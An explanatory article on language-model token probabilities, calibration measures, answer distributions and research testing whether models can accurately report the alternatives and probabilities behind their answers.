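# Can language models report the alternatives and probabilities behind their answers, and why do some APIs withhold token probabilities?

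## What are token probabilities, and what do they say about an answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write their replies this way.

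People who use language models see the chosen tokens but almost never the probabilities behind them. Some companies return a few of the probabilities through their API (the interface through which other programs send requests to a model), and others return none. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read all of them. With other models, users can ask the model what else it might have answered and how likely each option was. Whether the reply means anything depends on which probability the user is asking about, since the word can refer to at least three different numbers.

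### Scores, softmax and temperature

The last layer of the network outputs one number per token, called a logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a made-up example, a model with only four tokens in its vocabulary is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is". It assigns "Canberra" a logit of 4 and the other three tokens logits of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 65.7, so "Canberra" has a probability of 54.6/65.7, or 0.831.

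| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.831 | −0.185 | 0.979 | 0.579 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.112 | −2.185 | 0.018 | 0.213 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.041 | −3.185 | 0.002 | 0.129 |
| Perth | 0 | 0.015 | −4.185 | 0.0003 | 0.078 |

APIs that expose these numbers return them as log-probabilities, or logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A logprob of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means one half and −2.3 means one tenth. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for Google's developers, gives the example of a model labeling the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The label "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293. The corresponding probabilities are 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004, which leaves about one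 percent for tokens not listed.

Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it, as the last two columns of the table show, but the tokens' ranking by probability never changes. Near zero, the model picks the top token every time. The same network would therefore produce "Sydney" in 2%, 11% or 21% of runs, depending on a temperature setting that the user may not know.

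### One answer, many strings

Most answers are longer than one token. The probability of a whole string is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gives the example of models that write "23" as two tokens, so its probability is P("2") times P("3" given "2"). Suppose that "2" has probability 0.5 as the first token, and that "3" follows it with probability 0.6, "0" with 0.3, and the end of the reply with 0.1. Then "23" has probability 0.30, "20" has 0.15, and the answer "2" has 0.05. Using the first token's 0.5 as the probability of the answer "2" would overstate it by a factor of ten. The paper therefore counts a single-digit answer only if the next token is the marker that ends the text.

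An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each of these is at most 1, so long answers tend to have low probabilities. For example, ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35. Researchers therefore often compare the average logprob per token.

A second problem is that an answer's probability is split among its possible wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the replies "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If these had probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, and "Lyon" had the remaining 0.10, no single reply would reach one half, yet the model would answer Paris 90% of the time. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and *e* raised to the entropy gives an effective number of options. Here that number is 3.4 if each wording is counted separately and 1.4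 if wordings with the same meaning are grouped.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named the effect and showed how it distorts multiple-choice tests. In their example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option on the list, but "Bathtub", which is not on the list, takes much of the probability that would otherwise go to it. An option with many synonyms can therefore lose to a worse option with fewer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a limit on this effect. Synonyms cannot change which option comes first if the gap between the top two options exceeds all the probability that falls outside the list.

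The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning, which requires deciding which strings mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues' clustering method put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups, so it measured uncertainty that hardly mattered. It is even less clear which group an answer like "probably heads" belongs in.

### Three quantities

Grouping strings by meaning gives the answer distribution, which is how often a model would give each answer if someone asked it the same question many times. This distribution describes the model's behaviour at a given temperature and prompt, whereas a token probability describes one position in one text. The chance that an answer is right depends on the world as well as the model. Any particular answer is either right or wrong, so this chance refers to a class of cases, such as all the questions on which the model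 gave its top answer about 70% of the time.

When the answer is a single token that comes straight after the question, its token probability approximates how often the model would give that answer across repeated runs, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025). Even then, neither number need match the real-world probability. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model to flip a coin and reply with only the result. Both models answered "heads" in all ten runs, with an average token probability of 0.998 or higher, including when the prompt specified a fair coin. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, compared with 0.167 for a real die.

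Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that a model's token probabilities should often differ from the probabilities of the events it is predicting. Consider a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a model trained to predict correctly. Always answering "heads" is right 60% of the time, while answering "heads" in 60% of runs is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The best predictor therefore gives "heads" a token probability of 1, even though the coin lands heads with probability 0.6. On their view, researchers who find "overconfidence" in the token probabilities of such models are comparing two quantities that shouldn't be expected to match, and someone who wants the probability of the event should have the model write it out as a number.

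That seems right as an account of what training aims at, but token probabilities can still carry information about whether an answer is correct. Real models are not ideal predictors, and their probabilities can be far too high for every answer and still be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. How much information remains has to be measured, and it changes a lot once the model reasons before answering.

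### Models that reason first

A reasoning model produces a long text, the reasoning trace, before its answer. Providers often hide it. The probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is then a sum over every trace *r* that the model could have written:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that this differs from the probability that the same model would give the answer with no trace. An answer can also be likely without any single trace being likely. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) describes how an answer can draw joint support from many traces, none of them dominant.

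An example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this sum. A model is asked who the current British head of state is. It answers King Charles if its trace contains "The current year is 2024", and Queen Elizabeth if the year given is 2021. Suppose that 70% of traces contain 2024 and 30% contain 2021, and that each leads to its own answer with probability 0.999. The sum for King Charles is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.70. Two runs therefore give different answers 42% of the time, even though the logprobs of the final answer show a probability of 0.999 in nearly every run. They don't show the uncertainty because the model resolved it when it wrote the year, hundreds of tokens earlier.

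There are too many possible traces to compute the full sum, so researchers estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting how often each answer appears. If an answer's true share is 70%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points with 64 runs and 16 points with 8.

Researchers can also start from a partial trace and sample many endings to see where the answer was settled. Bigelow and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, led until the 34th token, where the distribution shifted sharply to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that, with enough samples, the distribution over final answers changes smoothly except at a few such forks. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues tracked the whole distribution in sixteen open-weight models. They found that traces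 with the same final answer and similar entropy along the way could still differ in which answers had led and when.

In at least one measured case, an answer's token probability, the share of runs that gave it, and its accuracy were all very different. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model without special reasoning training, 64 times on each of the 198 multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. The model wrote out its steps before answering, and a second batch of runs recorded the logprobs at the answer letter. Even when a run disagreed with the model's most common answer, the logprob of its chosen letter was typically at least 20.4 higher than that of the next-best letter. That is odds of several hundred million to one, or a probability of practically 1. On 83 questions, the most common answer appeared in between 50% and 75%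 of runs, but it was right on only 27.7% of those questions, barely better than guessing among four options.

These questions are hard for a weak model, and a stronger one would do better, but even strong models can give consistent answers that are wrong. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 got about nine in ten financial questions right. Of their errors, 60% were on questions where the model's answers agreed at least 80% of the time across rewordings.

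### Measuring whether a number is any good

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. If ten answers each have a confidence of 70%, seven of them should be right. Four answers are enough to show how the three standard ways to evaluate these scores differ. Suppose the first three are right and the fourth is wrong.

| Confidence in the four answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
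|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.135 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.83 | 0.296 |
| 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.188 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group of answers with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. A lower ECE is better. In the top row, both answers at 0.9 are right (a gap of 0.1) and one of the two at 0.6 is right (also 0.1), so the ECE is 0.10.

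AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The top row has three such pairs. The right answer scores higher in two of them (0.9 against 0.6) and ties in the third, so the AUROC is 2.5 out of 3, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. A lower score is better. The score for the top row is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.36)/4 = 0.135.

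Halving every confidence (second row) makes the scores badly calibrated but doesn't change the AUROC. Giving every answer the overall accuracy as its confidence (third row) produces a perfect ECE, even though identical scores can't distinguish one answer from another. The Brier score penalises both faults but doesn't show which one occurred. Anyone who calls a model's probabilities "good" therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

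By these measures, sampling several answers and counting how often each occurs usually works better than using token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for entropy over meanings and 0.691 for entropy over strings across 30 combinations of model and task. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per problem from eight open-weight models. Entropy over the sampled answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 in every model. The AUROC for entropy at the answer token ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the benchmark.

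The likely reason, as in the example about the monarch, is that the trace has usually stated the answer by the time the model gives it. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning raised the probability of the final answer whether or not it was right. They then blanked out every mention of the answer in the trace and recomputed the probabilities. A score for how well those probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones (0 is random, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.141 to 0.475, compared with 0.210 when they blanked the same number of random tokens. The ECE results are consistent with this explanation. The answer's string probability was the best calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, but with reasoning the share of runs that agreed was best in 13 of 16.

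Agreement can also mislead, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it raised the chance that two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model matched from 0.38 to 0.51. On multiple-choice questions, models can also guess correctly by luck. One model's agreement score on GPQA Diamond had an AUROC of only 0.605, and Althoubi estimates that more than half of its right answers there were lucky. This partly explains why Bahuguna found agreement so unreliable on the same benchmark.

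It also matters whether the AUROC compares answers across questions or answers to the same question. Across all questions, Bahuguna found that right answers had a large lead at the answer token slightly more often than wrong ones (82% against 76%), but found no detectable difference among different answers to the same question. A signal can help sort easy questions from hard ones and still be useless for choosing between a model's competing answers, which is what someone asking for alternatives usually wants to do.

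### What "considered" could mean

A request for the alternatives that a model considered has at least four readings.

An alternative could mean a token that had sizeable probability at some position, like "Sydney" at 0.11. Logprobs show these tokens directly, but many only change the wording, and a low probability doesn't make a token a bad choice. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their solutions to maths problems with each of the twenty likeliest first tokens. In the base version of Gemma4-31B, accuracy fell from 70% with the top token to 55% with the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one token, but its accuracy was almost the same when it was forced to start with the others.

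"Alternatives" could mean answers that the model gives in other runs. This is the everyday sense of the word, and a single run may contain no sign of those other answers.

An alternative could also mean an option that comes up in the reasoning trace. The model may name an option there only to dismiss it, so a mention is weak evidence that the model was close to choosing it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes a stricter test, which cuts the trace after each sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and looks for points where the model gives high probability to something other than its eventual answer.

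Finally, it could mean candidates represented in the network's internal activity, which may never become likely output tokens. Finding them requires access to the network itself.

The readings can give different results for a single reply. For example, in a run where the model wrote "The current year is 2024" and answered King Charles, no other name had a probability above 0.001 at the answer. The trace never mentions Queen Elizabeth, though she is the answer in 30% of runs. If the model then reports that it also considered her, the report is accurate about its other runs but wrong about the text it just produced.

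## What happens when a model is asked to list its alternatives and their probabilities?

Chatbots readily comply when a user asks what else they might have answered and how likely each option was. Researchers can check a list of next tokens against the model's actual logprobs, and a list of whole answers against how often the model gives each one over many runs.

### The next five words

OpenAI's API returned logprobs for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4, which came out in early 2023. In April of that year, a blogger tried to get around this by asking for the probabilities in a prompt. If GPT-3.5 could state its own next-word probabilities accurately, the same prompt might recover GPT-4's hidden ones.

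The test used passages of 50 to 500 words from the Pile, a public collection of text that includes code, patents and Wikipedia articles. The blogger used two prompts to ask GPT-3.5 for the five most likely next words and their probabilities, after showing it eleven passages with the real figures. One prompt looked like a data file of passages and logprobs, and the other like an exam. The blogger also scored a baseline that used no self-report. It assigned the model's top word, which anyone can get by running the model at temperature 0, a probability of 57%, the average for top words across the passages.

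| | Words shared with the real top five | Real top word listed first | Real top word anywhere in the list | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-file prompt | 1.37 | 55% | 65% | 0.26 |
| Exam prompt | 1.42 | 56% | 67% | 0.30 |
| Baseline | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.32 |

The agreement rate is the chance that a word drawn from the real distribution matches a word drawn from the stated distribution. It equals the sum, over all words, of the product of each word's two probabilities. If the real distribution gives A 0.5 and C 0.1, the stated distribution gives A 0.5 and C 0.02, and they share no other words, the agreement rate is 0.25 + 0.002, or 0.252. The figures in the table are lower bounds because the API showed only the top five words.

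A list can score higher on this odd measure by putting all its probability on the top word. Still, a perfect copy of the real distribution would score at least as well as the baseline. The baseline gets about 0.57 × 0.57, and a perfect copy gets at least the average of the squared top-word probabilities, which can't be lower than the square of their average. Both prompts scored below the baseline.

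More strikingly, the word GPT-3.5 was most likely to write next was missing from its list of five in about a third of cases. The lists did contain a little information about confidence. The model gave the first word on its list a probability of 0.80 on average when the real top word had a probability above 0.9, and 0.64 otherwise. This was an informal test of one model that is now very old, but more careful work from the same year found something similar.

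### Asking about a sentence and continuing it

It is hard to learn a model's probabilities by asking for them, partly because the question changes the text that the model is continuing. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the model computes probabilities for "are" and "is" as the next word. If a user instead quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the model computes probabilities for the first word of a reply. A model that could report its predictions perfectly would give "are" and "is" the same probabilities both times, but an actual model may not.

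Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, measured how much the probabilities a model assigns to a text can differ from those it assigns to replies to a question about that text. They made this comparison on four tasks, using three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with between 80 million and 3 billion parameters, and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models.

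| Task | Direct measurement | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | Probability of "wings" at the end of a sentence describing a butterfly | "What is the best next word?" |
| Choose between two words | "arrow" against "interview" as the last word of a sentence about an archer | Which of the two words is likelier to follow? |
| Judge one sentence | "Every child has studied" against "Every child have studied" | "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?" |
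| Compare two sentences | The same pair | "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" |

The direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as the questions. It gave the true last word a higher probability, and it more often favoured the plausible word or the grammatical sentence. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when the prompt told it that it was a helpful writing assistant. The questions worked better when both sentences were in the same prompt than when the model judged each one alone.

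For self-report, how closely the two sets of probabilities agree matters more than which set was more accurate. On word prediction, they correlated well when the question came first and the reply directly continued the passage. The correlation weakened as Hu and Levy put more words between the passage and the reply, and as the task became less like predicting a word. Asking for a list of alternatives with percentages is further from plain word prediction than anything they tried.

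Hu and Levy also got more information from their questions than an ordinary user would. They recorded the probabilities of the possible replies, so they could measure even a slight lean towards "Yes". Someone who reads only the reply "Yes" can't tell how strongly the model leaned towards it.

Hu and Levy applied their findings to linguistics, where researchers had been asking models whether sentences were grammatical and inferring from bad answers that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They argue that such failures prove little, because the knowledge may be present in the probabilities even if the model can't use it to answer a question. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between a speaker's competence and performance. Their experiments were limited to three kinds of question, with no worked examples, and left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI's API returned no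 token probabilities for chat models.

### Knowing the odds

Models have become much better since then at answering questions about probability. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024, since revised) tested whether a model that can state the odds correctly also follows them when it writes. The revised version covers ten open-weight models, including several from 2025. The researchers wrote about 1,300 scenarios in two forms. The explicit form is a multiple-choice question, such as how likely two fair dice are to add up to 7. The implicit form is a passage that stops just before the outcome ("The sum of their faces is equal to"), where the researchers read the model's probabilities for the next token.

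One of their cases involves Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, and a hospital worker named Sam. The prompt gives the rates of three conditions among staff on surgical wards, who make up 18% of the total, and among everyone else. Combining the two groups takes one line of arithmetic for each condition:

- burnout: 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%
- anxiety: 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%
- depression: 0.18 × 7% + 0.82 × 5% = 5.4%

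On the multiple-choice question about Sam's chance of having anxiety, the model assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, 11%. The researchers then had it complete a sentence about which condition Sam was most likely to have. It assigned 99.08% to anxiety, although burnout was more likely. In its explanation, it then calculated the correct rates for all three conditions but still wrote that anxiety had the highest.

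Some mismatches in this kind of test are not clearly errors. On Wagner and Abend's view of prediction, a token probability near 1 for the likeliest outcome isn't a mistake. But in Sam's case the model gave nearly all the probability to the wrong outcome, and Mondal and colleagues often found the same thing. In the coin scenarios, most models favoured the likeliest result when the passage described a single set of flips. They did much worse when it also mentioned an earlier set, though their multiple-choice answers mostly stayed accurate. For one fair die, Llama's next-token distribution was close to even, but adding a sentence that reported a previous roll shifted it towards repeating or avoiding that number.

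In the simplest scenarios, the model chooses between lettered options and is told that all of them are equally likely. With two options, the probability of "A" ranged from 0.72 in Llama 3.3 70B to 0.99 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. With six options, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.79, when an even split would be 0.167. When asked directly, the models say that the options are equally likely, as the scenario states, even though their own next-token probabilities are quite uneven.

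These passages stop right before the answer, so the model can't work through the arithmetic first. If it did, it would probably get Sam's diagnosis right more often. Calculation helps less when the model should answer at random.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave models a task that calls for randomness. A security agent inspects one of four servers each time, and the prompt tells it to choose each with equal probability so that an attacker can't exploit its choices. An attacker who knows the agent's habits will target the server it inspects least. If the agent does choose with equal probability, this attacker gets through 75% of the time, the lowest rate any policy for the agent can achieve.

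The researchers made 1,024 separate calls to each of three Gemini models. The attacker would have succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. That means Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected one of the servers about once in a thousand calls.

The models could work out that an even split was the best policy. In other tests, Gu and colleagues asked for one random draw at a time, for instance from the digits 0 to 9 or from a bell curve. The models' reasoning traces showed a good understanding of the requested distribution, but their draws didn't follow it. With the digits, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both failed a standard statistical test by a very large margin. Some preferences, such as those for 7 and 42, seem to come from the training data, while others depend on the order of the options. Models that had favoured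 "up" in a list of five moves switched to "left" and "right" when the researchers rearranged the list.

A language model draws each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can choose evenly among ten digits only if it gives each one a probability of 0.1. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B gave 66% to one digit and 31% to another. The base version of the same model, before the post-training that turned it into an assistant, gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Post-training therefore seems to cause much of the unevenness.

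Gu and colleagues found that temperatures from 0 to 2 didn't help enough, and that much higher ones mainly produced malformed replies. Turning off reasoning made things worse for Qwen3, which answered 42 every time when asked for a number from 1 to 100. Putting a random number in the prompt did work. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, for example, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, rounded the result down to 4 and counted along the list from zero to purple. Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more could use this method to choose among ten digits, and those with 8 billion or more could use it to sample from a bell curve.

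So the models could interpret and apply the distribution, but they had no usable source of randomness. A statement such as "Each server has a 25% chance" can therefore describe the policy perfectly but predict very poorly what the same model will do over a thousand calls. It would be a mistake to read the figure as a report of the model's behaviour.

Asking for many draws in a single reply gives different results again. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 digits at once, the digit counts sometimes came out fairly even. The model can balance the counts because each new digit depends on those already written, and in some runs the sequence repeated every ten digits. A list of alternatives in one reply is open to the same effect, because each item depends on the earlier ones.

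### Listing every answer

Most people who ask for alternatives want whole answers, and a complete list of those is hard to define. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, avoided this problem by using number sequences with more than one correct continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 if each term is 4*x* + 3, or with a second 15 under a rule that combines binary digits. The researchers told three OpenAI models which kinds of rules were allowed and asked for every possible continuation, up to five.

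The models mostly avoided wrong continuations, but they found at most 41% of the correct ones. When they were asked to list the rules instead of the next numbers, the best result was 49%. More worked examples in the prompt helped, up to the ten that would fit. More capable models didn't reliably do better. The oldest of the three, text-davinci-003, found the most rules, just ahead of GPT-4.

A model that leaves a correct answer off its list has failed to solve the puzzle, but it may still have accurately described what it would say. Bartsch and colleagues could check the logprobs only for text-davinci-003. Correct continuations that the model hadn't chosen almost always ranked above incorrect ones, and they take this as evidence that the model computes several answers internally. However, the median logprob of an unchosen correct continuation was around −13.8, a probability of about one in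 a million. Someone could run the model thousands of times without seeing such an answer.

To test for that failure, researchers have to compare the list with the model's own answer distribution.

### How SelfReflect scores a summary

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure for this comparison. It scores how well a piece of text, such as "most likely Edmund Barton, but it could also be Alfred Deakin", captures the answers a model gives over many runs.

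The idea behind it comes from statistics. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 50 times and wants to predict the next toss. The number of heads is all they need, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. Statisticians call such a number a sufficient statistic. By analogy, an ideal summary *S* of the sampled answers *A*₁ to *A*ₙ contains everything in them that helps to predict a further answer *B* from the same model:

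$$p(B \mid A_1, \dots, A_N) = p(B \mid S)$$

A summary fails this condition if it leaves out a common answer, adds an answer the model never gives, or gets the relative frequencies wrong.

Nobody can compute these probabilities over all possible strings, so Kirchhof and colleagues replace them with a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. Sample 50 answers to a question from the model, at temperature 1.
2. Sample a further answer and blank out one word, as in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
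3. Show a second model, the judge, the summary, and record the probabilities it gives to each possible missing word.
4. Show the judge the 50 sampled answers instead of the summary, and record its probabilities again.
5. Measure how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

In the paper's example, the judge gives "Barton" 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 after reading the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 after reading the samples. About a tenth of the probability has to move to make the two distributions match. In practice, the researchers flatten both distributions first, because judges tend to put nearly all the probability on one word. They repeat the test for every word of 50 further answers, except words like "the", and average the results over 1,000 questions from each dataset. A perfect summary would score 0. The judge is Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that gave almost the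 same results as one ten times its size.

Kirchhof and colleagues checked the SelfReflect metric in several ways. They generated pairs of summaries in which one was complete and the other was accurate but left out some of the possibilities or details. SelfReflect rated the complete summary better in 93% of cases, compared with 47% for a language model that simply graded the summaries. The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, SelfReflect's agreement with the majority was 0.69, and individual people's agreement with each other was 0.72.

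The metric doesn't penalise length, so a summary that included all 50 answers could get an excellent score. It also doesn't measure whether the answers are true, so if a model gives the same wrong answer in every run, the ideal summary is that wrong answer.

### What the lists contained

Kirchhof and colleagues ran twenty open-weight models on three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the hardest of the three. They tried four ways of producing a summary. The simplest was the greedy answer, the single reply the model gives at temperature 0, with no mention of alternatives. They also asked the model to summarise the possible answers, either directly or after written reasoning. Finally, they sampled 10 or 20 answers, pasted them into the prompt and had the same model summarise them.

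The table gives scores for six of the models, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Model | Questions where the model always gave the same answer | Greedy answer | Asked directly | Asked to reason first | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36% | 96 | 99 | 101 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
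| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

Asking a model to list its alternatives usually produced a worse description of its behaviour than a single answer that mentioned no alternatives. A few of the smaller models scored a point or two higher when asked for alternatives, but most of the larger ones scored several points lower. Reasoning before writing the description tended to make the description worse.

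The single answer is a stronger baseline than it looks, because when a model always gives the same answer to a question, that answer fully describes its behaviour and any alternative it adds is wrong. The larger models always gave the same answer on half the questions or more. But this explains only part of the result. On SimpleQA, Microsoft's Phi 4 always gave the same answer on only 3% of questions, so a single answer almost always left out a great deal. Asking the model directly for its alternatives and probabilities still did no better, with a score of 99 for both methods.

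To see what was going wrong, the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash sort 1,500 questions by whether Qwen2.5 72B's sampled answers differed and whether its reasoned summary offered more than one option.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

The samples differed on 46% of the questions, but the model hedged in its summary on 75%. It offered alternatives on 36% of questions even though its samples agreed, and offered none on another 7% even though they differed. Overall, the model hedged on 85% of the questions where its samples differed and 67% of those where they agreed, so Kirchhof and colleagues go a little too far in describing the hedging as nearly independent of the real spread of answers. However, part of that gap arises because some datasets are harder than others. Within SimpleQA, hedging was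 about as common when the samples agreed (91%) as when they differed (88%).

A model's summary of its possible answers can correctly express uncertainty but list the wrong alternatives. When asked for the date when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, the model gave 16 July 1679 in its summary as the most likely date and 15 August 1679 as another possibility. The paper prints ten of the model's sampled answers, which are ten different dates between 1616 and 1886, none of them in 1679. For the year of the artist Tatsuo Miyajima's first solo exhibition, all ten printed answers were 1988, but the summary added that it might have been as early as 1986.

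Such lists can still help someone looking for the correct answer. Across the Natural Questions items, the correct answer appeared in 71.3% of Qwen2.5 72B's greedy answers, 72.2% of the summaries it wrote when asked directly, and 74.1% of the summaries it wrote after reasoning. The gains are small, and longer texts have more chances to include the correct answer. But the gains suggest that some of the added options come from real knowledge of the subject, even when the model would rarely or never give them as its answer.

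### Why summarising samples works better

Sampling first and then summarising improved on the greedy answer for nearly every model, and 76.0% of the resulting summaries contained the correct answer. The exceptions were among the smallest models, such as Qwen2.5 0.5B, which gained nothing, perhaps because it was too weak to write a good summary. On a separate set of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored 88 for faithfulness, close to the 90 for summaries that people wrote from the same kind of samples.

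Once the answers are in the prompt, the model can summarise them without access to its own probabilities. It only has to notice that seven of the ten replies name the same road, and in principle a different model could do this equally well. The method's success is therefore no evidence that a model can report its own alternatives. It does show that models can describe a distribution in words when the prompt contains one, which makes it harder to attribute the other results to poor writing.

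Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 72B scored 84 with 10 samples and 82 with 40, and further samples made no difference. On average across the models, generating 10 answers and a summary took a little over twice as long as generating one answer. The gains were smaller when the prompt contained a Wikipedia page with the relevant information, because the models' answers already varied less.

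A summary can be faithful to the model's answers and still be unhelpful. One question asked which company announced in 2002 that it was moving production from Malmesbury in England to Malaysia. The summary of 50 samples gave Smiths Aerospace as the most likely answer, mentioned British Aerospace and Dyson, and then listed four more names. The correct answer is Dyson. The summary may well describe the model's answers accurately, but a reader who trusted its ranking would pick the wrong company.

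### Would better prompts or stronger models help?

Some of the mismatch in the table above probably comes from the wording of the prompts. Kirchhof and colleagues told the model to summarise "all possible answers to this question", which is a request about the subject, not about the model. A historian who was confident of 1988 might also mention that 1986 was possible, and that wouldn't be a false report of how the historian usually answers. A fairer test of self-report would ask the model which answers it would give if someone put the question to it fifty times.

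But the wording doesn't fully explain the hedging. The same prompts told the model to give a single answer without hedging if only one was clear, and to leave out options that were too unlikely. Qwen2.5 72B still hedged on two thirds of the questions where its samples agreed. The finding also applies to the lists chatbot users get, since they tend to ask for alternatives in similar words, but those lists don't measure how often the model would answer differently.

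The evidence on size is mixed. Among the seven Qwen2.5 models, asking directly was one point better than the greedy answer at 0.5 billion parameters, six points worse at 32 billion, and three points worse at 72 billion. Larger models repeat the same answer more often, which makes the greedy answer harder to beat, so these results don't mean that their self-reports are less accurate. On SimpleQA, however, the 72-billion-parameter model always gave the same answer on only 18% of questions, and asking directly was still four points worse, while a summary of 10 samples was seven points better. If self-report improves with size within this range, the improvement is too small for the metric to show.

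Models trained to reason at length did no better. Two versions of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on scored 96 and 104, against 93 and 103 for their greedy answers. Two other reasoning models did considerably worse than the greedy answer, but that comparison isn't really fair because the researchers couldn't turn off reasoning in those models and took the sampled answers from a related model, Qwen2.5 32B, instead. In effect, they asked one model to describe another. Even for Qwen3, the sampled answers came from runs without reasoning, and reasoning can change which answers a model gives. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a reasoning model can describe the answers it gives after reasoning.

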